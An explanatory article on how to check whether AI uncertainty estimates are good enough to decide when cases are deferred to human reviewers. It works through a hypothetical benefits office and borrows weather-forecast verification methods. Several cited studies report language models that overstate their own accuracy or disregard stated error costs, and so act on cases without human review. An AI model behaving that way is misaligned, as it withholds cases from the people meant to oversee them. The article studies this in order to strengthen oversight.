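# Judging whether AI uncertainty estimates are reliable enough to trigger deferral to humans

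## What it means to defer on an uncertainty estimate

Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of acting on an automated system's answer. For each case, the system produces an answer and an uncertainty signal, which is any number meant to show how likely the answer is to be wrong or how far off it may be. A rule compares the signal with a fixed value called the deferral threshold. If the signal indicates more uncertainty than the threshold allows, a person takes the case. Otherwise, the organisation acts on the answer.

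*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea of deferring uncertain cases to work by Chow in 1957, and papers since then have called it the reject option, selective prediction, abstention, referral or escalation. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which f(x) is the system's answer to case x, and s(x) is a rule that equals 1 if the answer stands and 0 if the case goes elsewhere. Coverage is the probability that s(x) = 1, which is the share of cases the system keeps. Risk is the average loss on those cases alone. The deferral rate is one minus coverage. An organisation usually has to give up some coverage to lower the risk, and how much depends on the uncertainty estimate.

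The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used such a rule in its survey of workplace injuries, where each report needs codes for the worker's occupation, the part of the body hurt and so on. The Bureau uses the computer's code if the computer's confidence is above a threshold, and a human's code otherwise. Staff chose the threshold by comparing the codes produced at different values with a gold standard and looking for the best overall quality. The computer assigned 26 percent of occupation codes in 2014 and an estimated 91 percent in 2018.

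A language model can also make the comparison itself. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes a model that makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right and escalates to a human if that chance falls below a threshold. The study tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval, content moderation and predicting hotel cancellations. In 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a test condition (66 percent), the model overestimated its own accuracy. An overconfident model acts without human review on cases it should have escalated.

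### A running example

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to decide 10,000 claims a week. A caseworker's review costs 10 euros, so reviewing every claim would cost 100,000 euros a week. An uncaught error costs 200 euros, counting the wrong payment, the appeal and the correction. If caseworkers catch every error they are shown, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 5 percent, which is 10 divided by 200. The office would like to review exactly those claims, but it has only the AI's uncertainty estimate to identify them.

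*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a similar system that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing. The model picks out benefit claims for review, and staff make all the decisions. The invented assistant has more power because it settles most claims alone.

### Where the signal comes from

An ensemble is a set of predictions for the same case. Its spread is how far apart those predictions are, usually measured by their standard deviation. Two of the three common signals are forms of spread.

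Developers can train several networks separately on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The standard version of this method is the deep ensemble, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) dates to 2017. The paper rates it the gold standard for quality, but also among the most computationally demanding methods to run.

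Users of a language model rarely have several separately trained copies, so they ask one model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "sampling-based" for methods that compare responses to the same question, whether it is repeated exactly or slightly altered.

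The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence expressed in the model's output, either as a number given on request or as hedging words that a reader interprets. It requires only one answer and no access to the model's internals, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the expressed confidence matches how often the model is correct.

For one housing claim, the office might find that four of five networks favour payment, that seven of ten repeated answers do, and that the model's stated confidence is 95 percent. Only a comparison with known outcomes can show which of these numbers to trust.

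### Doubt that more data would remove

Suppose the claim form never asks whether an adult son lives at home, and the answer changes the entitlement. Two households can then send in identical forms but deserve different decisions, and a million more forms of the same kind would not help the assistant tell them apart. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose a claimant draws a pension from a country that appeared four times in the training data. The assistant handles this claim poorly because it has seen too few examples, and more of them would fix the problem. This is called epistemic uncertainty.

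Textbooks often misleadingly call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues point out in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications* (2023) that machine-learning researchers count all uncertainty in the given dataset as aleatoric, whether it comes from chance or from information that nobody recorded. Adding a question about the son to the form removes some of this "irreducible" uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty may rise at the same time, because the network now has to learn a more complicated relationship from the same number of claims. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

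The distinction still matters for deferral because different signals measure different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose five networks all put the chance that the household with the missing answer qualifies at 50 percent. The spread among their probabilities is zero, but whatever the assistant decides has an even chance of being wrong.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, find the opposite gap in older methods, which consider only aleatoric uncertainty and so assume plentiful training data. Their own predictor abstains when its expected regret, the performance gap between the trained model and an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution of the data, exceeds the cost of rejecting a case. Under that rule, the office would send the foreign pension to a caseworker and keep the claim with the missing answer, since even an ideal predictor could only guess from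 that form. This is sensible if caseworkers see only the form, but a mistake if they can phone to ask about the son, as most can. An uncaught error costs the office 200 euros whichever kind of uncertainty led to it, so it is safer to estimate the total chance of error.

### One more member of the ensemble

Weather forecasters had to judge uncertainty estimates long before chatbots gave them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operational forecasting in 1979, running a single simulation at a time. Some forecasts held up well for days while others went badly wrong within one or two, because small errors in the starting conditions can grow quickly when the atmosphere is in an unpredictable state. In December 1992 the centre began running ensembles of 33 ten-day simulations three times a week, with each simulation starting from slightly different conditions.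 The closer together the simulations stay, the more reason a forecaster has to be confident.

That reasoning fails if the fan is too narrow, and forecasters soon developed ways to check for this. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (Heinrich, 2020) credits three groups with independently proposing, in 1996 and 1997, to look at where the observed value ranks among the ensemble members. If the ensemble is reliable, the real outcome should behave like one more member. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) defines this condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labels of the truth and the members leaves their joint distribution unchanged. With ten members, the truth should be the highest of the eleven values about one time in eleven. If it is the highest or lowest far more often than that, the usual interpretation is that the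 spread is too small (underdispersion). The same paper also warns that an ensemble can pass the common tests and still be unreliable.

This check doesn't depend on how the ensemble members were produced, so it also applies to AI. Haynes and colleagues applied forecasters' tests to neural networks, and developers of AI weather models now use these tests routinely. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents one such model, cautions that spread can match error on average over the whole map without tracking it from place to place. This matters for deferral because a benefits office decides claims one at a time, and a spread that is right only on average is little help in choosing which claims to send to a human.

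A bigger ensemble does not fix the problem either. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to produce 500 forecasts of sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The ensemble beat random draws from past records at each gauge taken alone, but did worse than those draws at capturing how sea levels at the gauges rise and fall together. In parallel experiments on a simplified atmosphere, more training data did not close the gap.

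The weather analogy only partly fits benefit claims. A monthly award in euros can be ranked among the ensemble members' predictions, just as a temperature can. A decision to grant or refuse is more like whether it rains. To check probability forecasts of rain, forecasters group all the occasions on which they gave the same probability and count how often it rained. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a US research consortium's course for forecasters, describes a case in which events forecast at 70 percent happened only about 40 percent of the time.

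### Size, order and cost

That 70 percent forecast failed on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration concerns the size of the signal, so about 3 percent of claims with a stated 3 percent chance of error should be wrong. This can't be checked from a single claim. For example, *Ensemble Verification I* (Leutbecher, 2024) asks trainees at ECMWF whether an ensemble's forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain was good if it then rained, and they can't tell from that one day.

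Uncertainty estimates can be accurate on average and still not help decide which claims to defer to a human. Leutbecher's example is a forecast that repeats the long-run climate every day, which is perfectly reliable as long as the climate is stable but has no skill. The office could do the same by attaching its average error rate to every claim. It also needs ranking, which means giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. Estimates have one property without the other often enough that *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates calibration and discrimination (another word for ranking) separately.

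*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning what people gain by using it. Leutbecher gives the example of a desert, where an accurate forecast of blue sky has very little value. In the benefits office, the signal has value if decisions made with it cost less than decisions made without it. That depends partly on the caseworkers, because even a flawless signal saves no money if they repeat the assistant's mistakes.

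Ten invented claims show how much these can differ. The third column gives the error rate the office would find if it checked thousands of claims like the one in that row.

| Claim | Chance of error according to the signal | Actual chance of error | Above 5% according to the signal? | Actually above 5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2% | 1% | no | no |
| B | 0.4% | 2% | no | no |
| C | 0.6% | 3% | no | no |
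| D | 0.8% | 4% | no | no |
| E | 1.2% | 6% | no | yes |
| F | 1.6% | 8% | no | yes |
| G | 2.4% | 12% | no | yes |
| H | 3.2% | 16% | no | yes |
| I | 4.0% | 20% | no | yes |
| J | 5.6% | 28% | yes | yes |

The signal ranks the claims perfectly, but each claim's true risk is five times what the signal indicates. An office that treats the signal as the true risk reviews only claim J, which costs 10 euros. The other nine claims contain an expected 0.72 errors, which cost 144 euros, bringing the expected total to 154 euros. Reviewing all ten claims would have cost 100 euros, so in this case the office would have done better to ignore the signal.

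Once the office knows about the factor of five, it can correct for it by lowering the threshold from 5 percent to 1 percent on the signal's own scale, which sends claims E to J to caseworkers. Those six reviews cost 60 euros, and the remaining four claims carry 0.1 expected errors, or 20 euros, so the total drops to 80 euros. If all 10,000 claims in a week came in this mix, the change would save 74,000 euros without any improvement to the assistant. A signal that reads 10 percent for every claim would be right on average, because the ten claims contain one expected error between them. But no threshold could separate one claim from another, so the office would have to either review everything for 100 euros or review nothing and expect to lose 200 euros.

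To learn the factor, the office needs a verification set, meaning cases that have known correct answers and were not used in training. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on software that labels the individual pixels of an image, uses such a set to choose the deferral thresholds that remove the most error for the least loss of coverage.

Real signals are rarely wrong by one constant factor, however. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the estimate averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78. But it was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition with toxic comments. Lowering the threshold to stop the needless loan referrals would let more wrong verdicts on comments through. An office with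 such a signal would need a separate threshold for each kind of case, and enough checked cases of each kind to set it.

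## Working out what the decision needs from the estimate

Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer to a claim is correct. Acting on the answer then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 200 euros, while a review costs 10. As long as caseworkers never make mistakes, the benefits office's 5 percent rule tells it to defer when 10 < (1 − p) × 200, which is the same as

p < 1 − 10/200 = 0.95.

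In general, the deferral threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 0.50, and if it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 0.99. When errors are expensive, the office therefore has to tell a 98 percent claim from a 99.5 percent claim. Estimates in that range are hard to check because errors there are rare.

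DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the estimate of p is perfectly calibrated. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves a similar result for models that choose from a list of options and assign a probability to each. If the model is calibrated, this threshold does better than every other rule based only on the model's confidence.

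The cost of a review is usually easier to find than the cost of an error, which is often closer to a guess. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies the same kind of rule to content moderation, calculates review cost by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. Where nobody wants to put a price on an error, Brom suggests counting the extra reviews a stricter rule needs for each error it avoids. Suppose that raising the office's threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 would add 300 reviews and catch 12 more errors, or 25 reviews per error. The change is worth making only if the office thinks an error is worse than 25 reviews. At 200 euros, an error is only as bad as 20 reviews, so the change would not be worth making.

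### Chow's rule and the cost–loss model

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition and how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. In the formal version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), a system should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

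Stating the rule in terms of expected loss allows for mistakes that cost different amounts. If a wrong payment cost the office 100 euros and a wrong refusal cost 400, the threshold would be 0.90 for answers that grant a claim and 0.975 for answers that refuse one.

Brom also uses Chow's rule to show that, at any threshold, accuracy on the accepted cases can't exceed the average probability of the most likely answer, given what the system knows about each case. For the households whose form never asks about the adult son, that probability was 50 percent. A better threshold can defer those claims, but the assistant can answer them more accurately only if it has more information.

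Weather forecasters use the same arithmetic for precautions. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces their cost–loss model back to the early twentieth century. A road authority can pay C to grit a road, or risk losing L if ice forms. If the forecast probabilities are reliable, it should grit whenever the probability of ice is above C/L. For the benefits office, C is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong answer, so C/L is 0.05. Richardson lists ratios from real decisions, and most are similarly low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

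### When caseworkers make mistakes too

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers always produce correct labels, a deliberate simplification that keeps the effects of the threshold and the review budget visible. Caseworkers make mistakes, so an office can't rely on this assumption when setting a real threshold.

Let h be the share of claims that caseworkers get wrong. Deferring now costs 10 + h × 200, and comparing this with (1 − p) × 200 gives a lower threshold:

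p < 1 − h − 10/200.

If caseworkers get 4 percent of claims wrong, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.91. Acting on a claim with p = 0.93 costs an expected 14 euros, while deferring it costs 18: 10 for the review and 8 for the caseworker's possible mistake. An office that kept the old threshold would defer this claim and lose an expected 4 euros.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) reaches the same formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one, with the larger model's accuracy replacing 1 − h.

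A single value of h assumes that caseworkers are equally good at every claim. The more general rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) is to defer a case if the model's expected loss on it is higher than the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. Without the expert's loss, this is Chow's rule. If caseworkers got 20 percent of foreign pension claims wrong, the threshold for those claims would be only 0.75. A separate test is needed to find out whether people really do worse on the cases that are hard for machines.

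### What a wrong estimate costs

The rule works only if the office knows p, but the office has only an estimate. Suppose again that caseworkers never err, and that a claim's true p is 0.85 but the signal's estimate is 0.97. The office acts on the answer, and its expected loss is 0.15 × 200 = 30 euros, when a review would have cost 10.

Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If the true p is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.90, the office pays 10 euros for a review when acting would have had an expected cost of 2 euros. A needless review wastes at most 10 euros, while acting on an answer that is certain to be wrong costs 190 euros more than a review.

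Many errors in the estimate cost nothing. A claim with a true p of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.60 still goes to a caseworker, as it should. An error adds cost only when it puts the claim on the wrong side of the threshold, and the extra cost is then 200 euros times the distance between the true p and 0.95. For the first claim above, that is 200 × 0.10 = 20 euros. This distance can't be larger than the error in the estimate, so each percentage point of error costs the office at most 2 euros per claim. Shaikh proves a bound of this kind for models that can hand over partway through an answer, and uses it to argue that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for handing over.

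DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the assistant overstates p by 12 points on every claim, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.83, and every claim with a true p between 0.83 and 0.95 goes unreviewed. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

### Fixed costs or fixed staff

Suppose instead that the office has enough caseworkers for exactly 1,000 reviews a week. It sorts the week's claims by the signal and sends the 1,000 most uncertain ones to caseworkers. It no longer needs a threshold of 0.95, nor does it need the scores' values to be accurate. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that only the order of the scores matters here, because any change that preserves the order selects the same cases.

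The ten invented claims in the earlier table show this. If the week's 10,000 claims come in that mix, 1,000 of them contain errors, and the 1,000 reviews go to claims like J, 28 percent of which are wrong. The signal's 5.6 percent estimate of J's risk makes no difference. Gulati and Wunder's formula for the error rate among unreviewed cases is the overall error rate × (1 − the share of errors caught) / (1 − the share of cases reviewed). Here that is 10% × 0.72/0.90, or 8 percent.

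The office can't tell from the order alone whether 1,000 reviews is a sensible number. In this mix it is far too few, because even claims like E, with a 6 percent chance of error, are worth reviewing. An office with a calibrated signal could work this out in advance. Without one, it can check how many of the least uncertain claims the caseworkers review turn out to be wrong. If it is more than one in twenty, the office should probably pay for more reviews.

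When humans can review only a small share of cases, the estimate has to rank the most uncertain cases well, and an overall score may not show whether it does. Gulati and Wunder compared two signals from the same language models on maths problems: the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model, the usual measure of ranking showed no clear difference between the two. But when only 5 percent of answers could be reviewed, choosing them with the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. The usual measure in effect averages over every possible review budget, so it gives a budget of 80 percent as much weight as one of 5 percent.

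Some organisations promise a level of accuracy on the cases they automate, instead of setting a cost or a number of reviews. Franc and colleagues prove that under all three goals, the best strategy is to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cutoff. A signal that orders the cases correctly is enough to build this strategy, but the cutoff depends on the goal. If the office promised that at least 95 percent of its automated decisions would be right, it could accept claims A to F, whose average error rate is 4 percent. The cost rule would accept only A to D. Claims E and F have error rates of 6 and 8 percent, and are accepted only because the safer claims bring the average down. Accepting both without review has an expected cost of 28 euros, while reviewing them would cost 20.

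### Putting a value on the signal

The cost–loss model also gives a way to score a signal in terms of money saved. Richardson compares the user's average expense with two others. One is the expense of the best fixed policy, which for the office means reviewing everything or reviewing nothing, whichever is cheaper. The other is the expense with perfect knowledge, when caseworkers see only the claims that are actually wrong. Relative economic value is

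V = (cost of the best fixed policy − cost with the signal) / (cost of the best fixed policy − cost with perfect knowledge).

A signal that doesn't reduce losses scores 0, and perfect knowledge scores 1. A signal scores below 0 if following it leads to greater losses than ignoring it.

For 10,000 claims in the mix of the ten-claim table, reviewing everything costs 100,000 euros and reviewing nothing costs 200,000, so the best fixed policy costs 100,000. With perfect knowledge, the office would review only the 1,000 wrong claims, for 10,000 euros. These are the results for the signal:

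| How the office uses the signal | Weekly cost | Relative economic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes it at face value | 154,000 euros | −0.60 |
| Corrects for the factor of five | 80,000 euros | 0.22 |

Even the corrected signal, with its perfect ranking, achieves less than a quarter of the possible savings, because most of the claims it sends to caseworkers are correct and it cannot identify the wrong ones.

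*GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI model for ensemble weather forecasts, uses this measure but calculates the value at every possible threshold and keeps the highest. Both rows of the table would then score 0.22. This version measures what users could gain if they found the best threshold, so an office that plans to use the signal as given should calculate the value at the threshold it will apply.

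The measure can also mislead because it is relative. If caseworkers get 4 percent of claims wrong, the office's best policy with this signal is to review claims G to J, and its weekly cost rises from 80,000 to 120,000 euros. Yet V rises from 0.22 to 0.37, because reviewing everything has also become a much worse option.

The same forecast can be worth more to some users than to others. Richardson shows that ECMWF's single forecast of rain five days ahead was worth up to 40 percent as much as a perfect forecast to users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) near 0.3, and nothing to those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities helped users across a much wider range of ratios, because each user could choose a probability threshold that suited their own ratio.

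Users with a low C/L, such as the benefits office, also need a finely graded signal. Suppose the office asks the assistant each question ten times and, in the best case, each answer is wrong independently with that claim's own chance of error. All ten answers would be right for 74 percent of claims with a 3 percent risk and for 54 percent of claims with a 6 percent risk. The office's threshold lies between these two risks, but ten answers are too few to separate the two groups. In an idealised study of perfectly reliable ensembles, Richardson found that for a rare event and users with mostly low C/L ratios, the benefit kept increasing as the ensemble grew to several hundred members.

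### Leaving the comparison to the model

The calculations so far assume that the office itself compares the estimate with the threshold. A language model that decides when to call a person has to supply both the estimate and the threshold, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the two separately.

The study tested eight models from four families on decisions that people had already made or recorded, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the record. Each model made a prediction, was shown that prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the study could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which it calls the model's implicit threshold.

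The implicit thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Even related models differed widely. GPT-5-nano, the smaller version of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent, and the two sizes of Qwen3.5 differed by 25 points. The prompts in these runs gave no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an office that installed GPT-5-mini without checking its threshold would get a model that tends to act on claims with a p of 0.60, at an expected loss of 80 euros each.

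A model's confidence doesn't tell you its escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97 percent, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 percent, yet it still escalated most of the time. The overconfidence the study found in most of its tests is therefore a separate fault from a badly placed threshold, and a model can have both.

The researchers then tried to move the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75 percent, and let them reason longer. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

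| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because it predicted better but also escalated less. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning fully solved the problem only when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, which an office wouldn't have. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. With the hint, the model then chose correctly every time on film ratings, a task it had not seen in training. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent. The model did the same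 arithmetic on an accuracy it had made up, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and at a cost ratio of four it was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. At the office's ratio of 20, guesses in that range would send every claim to a caseworker.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model without giving it any accuracy figure. The prompt names a target, such as 0.9, and the model must answer or abstain so that at least that share of its answers is correct. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The target did control this one model's behaviour, which earlier attempts had failed to achieve. But 81 percent is 9 points short of the highest target, and the office's 0.95 lies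 outside the range used in training.

Models without such training give mixed results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions, then asked the questions again with the option to abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. Strengthening the internal confidence signal in one model, Gemma 3 27B, made it abstain less. The models also adjusted when the prompt told them to answer only above a stated level of confidence.

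In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a penalty instead. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The office's costs correspond to a penalty of 19. The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty grew, and kept answering nearly all questions, even very hard ones. The prompt may explain the difference from Kumaran's result, since a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

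An organisation can avoid the problem by asking the model only for its confidence and making the comparison in ordinary software. Wang and colleagues tried this on their hardest test, with penalties of 10 and above, and all ten models did better. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But none of the ten reached zero, the score a model would have got by never answering. With calibrated confidence, the rule could not have averaged less than zero, so the remaining losses came from the confidence figures.

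## Checking whether the spread matches the error

Uncertainty estimates are easiest to check on a verification set when the answer is a number. Suppose a benefits office uses ten separately trained networks to predict a claimant's monthly award, and its assistant pays the average prediction. The office also has a verification set of 200 past claims for which senior caseworkers worked out the correct amount.

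### Where the correct answer falls

For each claim, the office sorts the ten predictions from lowest to highest and counts how many are below the correct award. The correct award's rank is that count plus one, so it ranges from 1, when no predictions are below it, to 11, when all ten are. If the correct award equals one or more predictions, the office picks its rank at random from the tied positions. A rank histogram is a bar chart showing how many of the 200 claims have each rank.

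If the ensemble is reliable, all eleven ranks are equally likely and each bar should hold about 18 claims. The two outer bars, which contain the claims whose awards fell outside the range of the ten predictions, should together hold 2/11 of the claims, or 18.2 percent.

Even a perfect ensemble will miss these figures slightly in a sample of 200. The standard error of the outer share is √(0.182 × 0.818 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, so anything from about 13 to 24 percent is unremarkable. These invented counts are not:

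| Rank of the correct award | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of claims | 38 | 19 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 36 |

The outer bars hold 74 claims, or 37 percent, which is almost seven standard errors too many.

Because a finite sample always leaves some unevenness, forecasters also test all the bars at once, as *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) explains. In the chi-square test, the office squares each count's difference from the expected 18.2, divides it by 18.2 and adds up the results. Here the total is 53, while a reliable ensemble would produce a total above 18.3 only one time in twenty.

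These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that forecasts from nearby places and times do not count as separate evidence. Similarly, twenty claims from one housing block, all affected by the same misread rent, give the office less evidence than twenty unrelated claims.

The counts in the table form a U, which usually means the spread is too small. A dome, with too many claims in the middle ranks, would suggest the spread is too large. A slope would suggest bias. If too many correct awards fall in the high ranks, the predictions are generally too low.

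Some models produce a probability distribution instead of separate members. For these models, the office can record what fraction of the distribution lies below the correct award. Forecasters call this fraction the probability integral transform, and its histogram should be flat for the same reason.

### How far the predictions miss

A correct award gets rank 11 whether it is one euro above the highest prediction or 500 euros above it, so the office needs a second calculation to compare the size of the spread with the size of the errors.

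Suppose again that the correct answer y is exchangeable with the n members x₁ to xₙ. Any two of these n + 1 values then differ by the same squared amount on average, which we can call D. The usual ensemble variance S², with n − 1 in the denominator, is half the average squared difference between pairs of members, so its expected value is D/2. For any single case, it is also true that

average of (xᵢ − y)² = (ensemble mean − y)² + S² × (n − 1)/n.

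The left side has the expected value D. Substituting D/2 for S² and rearranging gives

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × expected variance.

The factor (n + 1)/n is needed because the mean of a few members is slightly off by chance. It adds 10 percent to the variance for ten members and 2 percent for fifty.

The spread–error ratio puts this relation into a single number:

ratio = √[(n + 1)/n × average variance ÷ average squared error].

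Suppose the office measures awards in units of ten euros and finds an average variance of 4 across the 200 claims. With ten members, the squared error should average 4.4. If it averages 17.6, the ratio is √(4.4/17.6) = 0.5, so the typical error is twice what the spread implies.

That can be expensive. Say the office counts an award as wrong if it is off by more than 20 euros. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of a wrong award reaches the office's 5 percent limit when their standard deviation is 10.2 euros. But if the ratio is 0.5 on these claims too, a predicted standard deviation of 10.2 euros means a real one of 20.4 euros, and 33 percent of the awards are wrong. Acting on such a claim without review costs about 65 euros on average, while a review costs 10.

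The office should average the variances and then take the square root. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 euros on half the claims and 30 euros on the other half. The spread is then 22.4 euros, whereas averaging the standard deviations directly would give 20. Using 20 would give even a perfect large ensemble a ratio of 0.89 instead of 1.

### Whether larger spread means larger errors

A ratio of 1 shows only that the spread is right on average. The table below uses invented data for two ensembles with the same spreads. The office has sorted its 200 claims by spread and divided them into four groups of 50.

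| Claims | Spread, corrected for ensemble size | Typical error, ensemble A | Typical error, ensemble B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 with the smallest spread | 10 euros | 11 euros | 27 euros |
| Next 50 | 20 euros | 19 euros | 28 euros |
| Next 50 | 30 euros | 31 euros | 27 euros |
| 50 with the largest spread | 40 euros | 40 euros | 27 euros |

The typical error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Both ensembles have an overall ratio within 1 percent of the ideal. But ensemble B makes errors of the same size whatever its spread, so deferring its most uncertain claims would be no better than deferring claims at random.

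A spread–skill plot graphs these columns, with spread on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical. Ensemble A's points lie close to the diagonal, where spread equals error. A point above the diagonal means the ensemble is overconfident at that level of spread, and a point below means it is underconfident. With 50 claims in each group, the typical error is uncertain by about 10 percent, so small departures from the diagonal could be due to chance.

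Comparing the spread with the error across groups of claims works better than correlating them claim by claim, because a single claim with a large spread can still be exactly right by luck. Van Schaeybroeck (2015) notes in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* that the error at a given spread varies considerably even when the forecasts are perfectly reliable. For normally distributed errors, the correlation between the standard deviation and the absolute error can't exceed about 0.80.

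Hopson, Weiss and Webster's *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill* reports a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 between spread and error for ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin. Even when a randomly chosen ensemble member stood in for the truth, which makes the ensemble perfect by construction, the correlation was only 0.49 to 0.68. An ensemble with a correlation of 0.4 might therefore be fairly good, and a forecasting office could be wrong to discard it on that basis.

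The spread also has to vary enough to be worth computing. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that the spread is likely to be most informative when it is unusually large or small. If it hardly changes from case to case, a single figure for the typical error would do almost as well. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* therefore gives two things to check in an ensemble, one of which is whether the spread varies enough to justify the computation.

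Hopson and colleagues also recommend a tougher comparison, against a simple statistical model that estimates the error from the size of the forecast. On the Brahmaputra rainfall, such a model did slightly better than the ECMWF ensemble on the first days of the forecast and slightly worse on later days. The office could likewise estimate the error from the size of the award. If large awards are simply harder to get right, a rule that sends them all to caseworkers might work as well as ten networks and cost much less.

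### A score for the whole forecast

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy and spread together. It compares two curves: the predicted probability that the answer is at or below each value, and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the correct answer. The score is the area under the squared difference between them. For an ensemble, this works out as

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − half the average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

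where the second average covers all n² pairs, including each member with itself. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the prediction.

Suppose three networks predict 480, 500 and 520 euros and the correct award is 510. Their average error is 16.7 euros, and subtracting half their average difference, 8.9, gives a score of 7.8 euros, where lower is better. A single prediction of 500 would score 10, the size of its error. If the correct award were exactly 500, the ensemble would score 4.4 and the single prediction 0. Spread improves the score when the central prediction misses and worsens it when that prediction is right, so over many cases an ensemble scores best when its spread roughly matches its errors.

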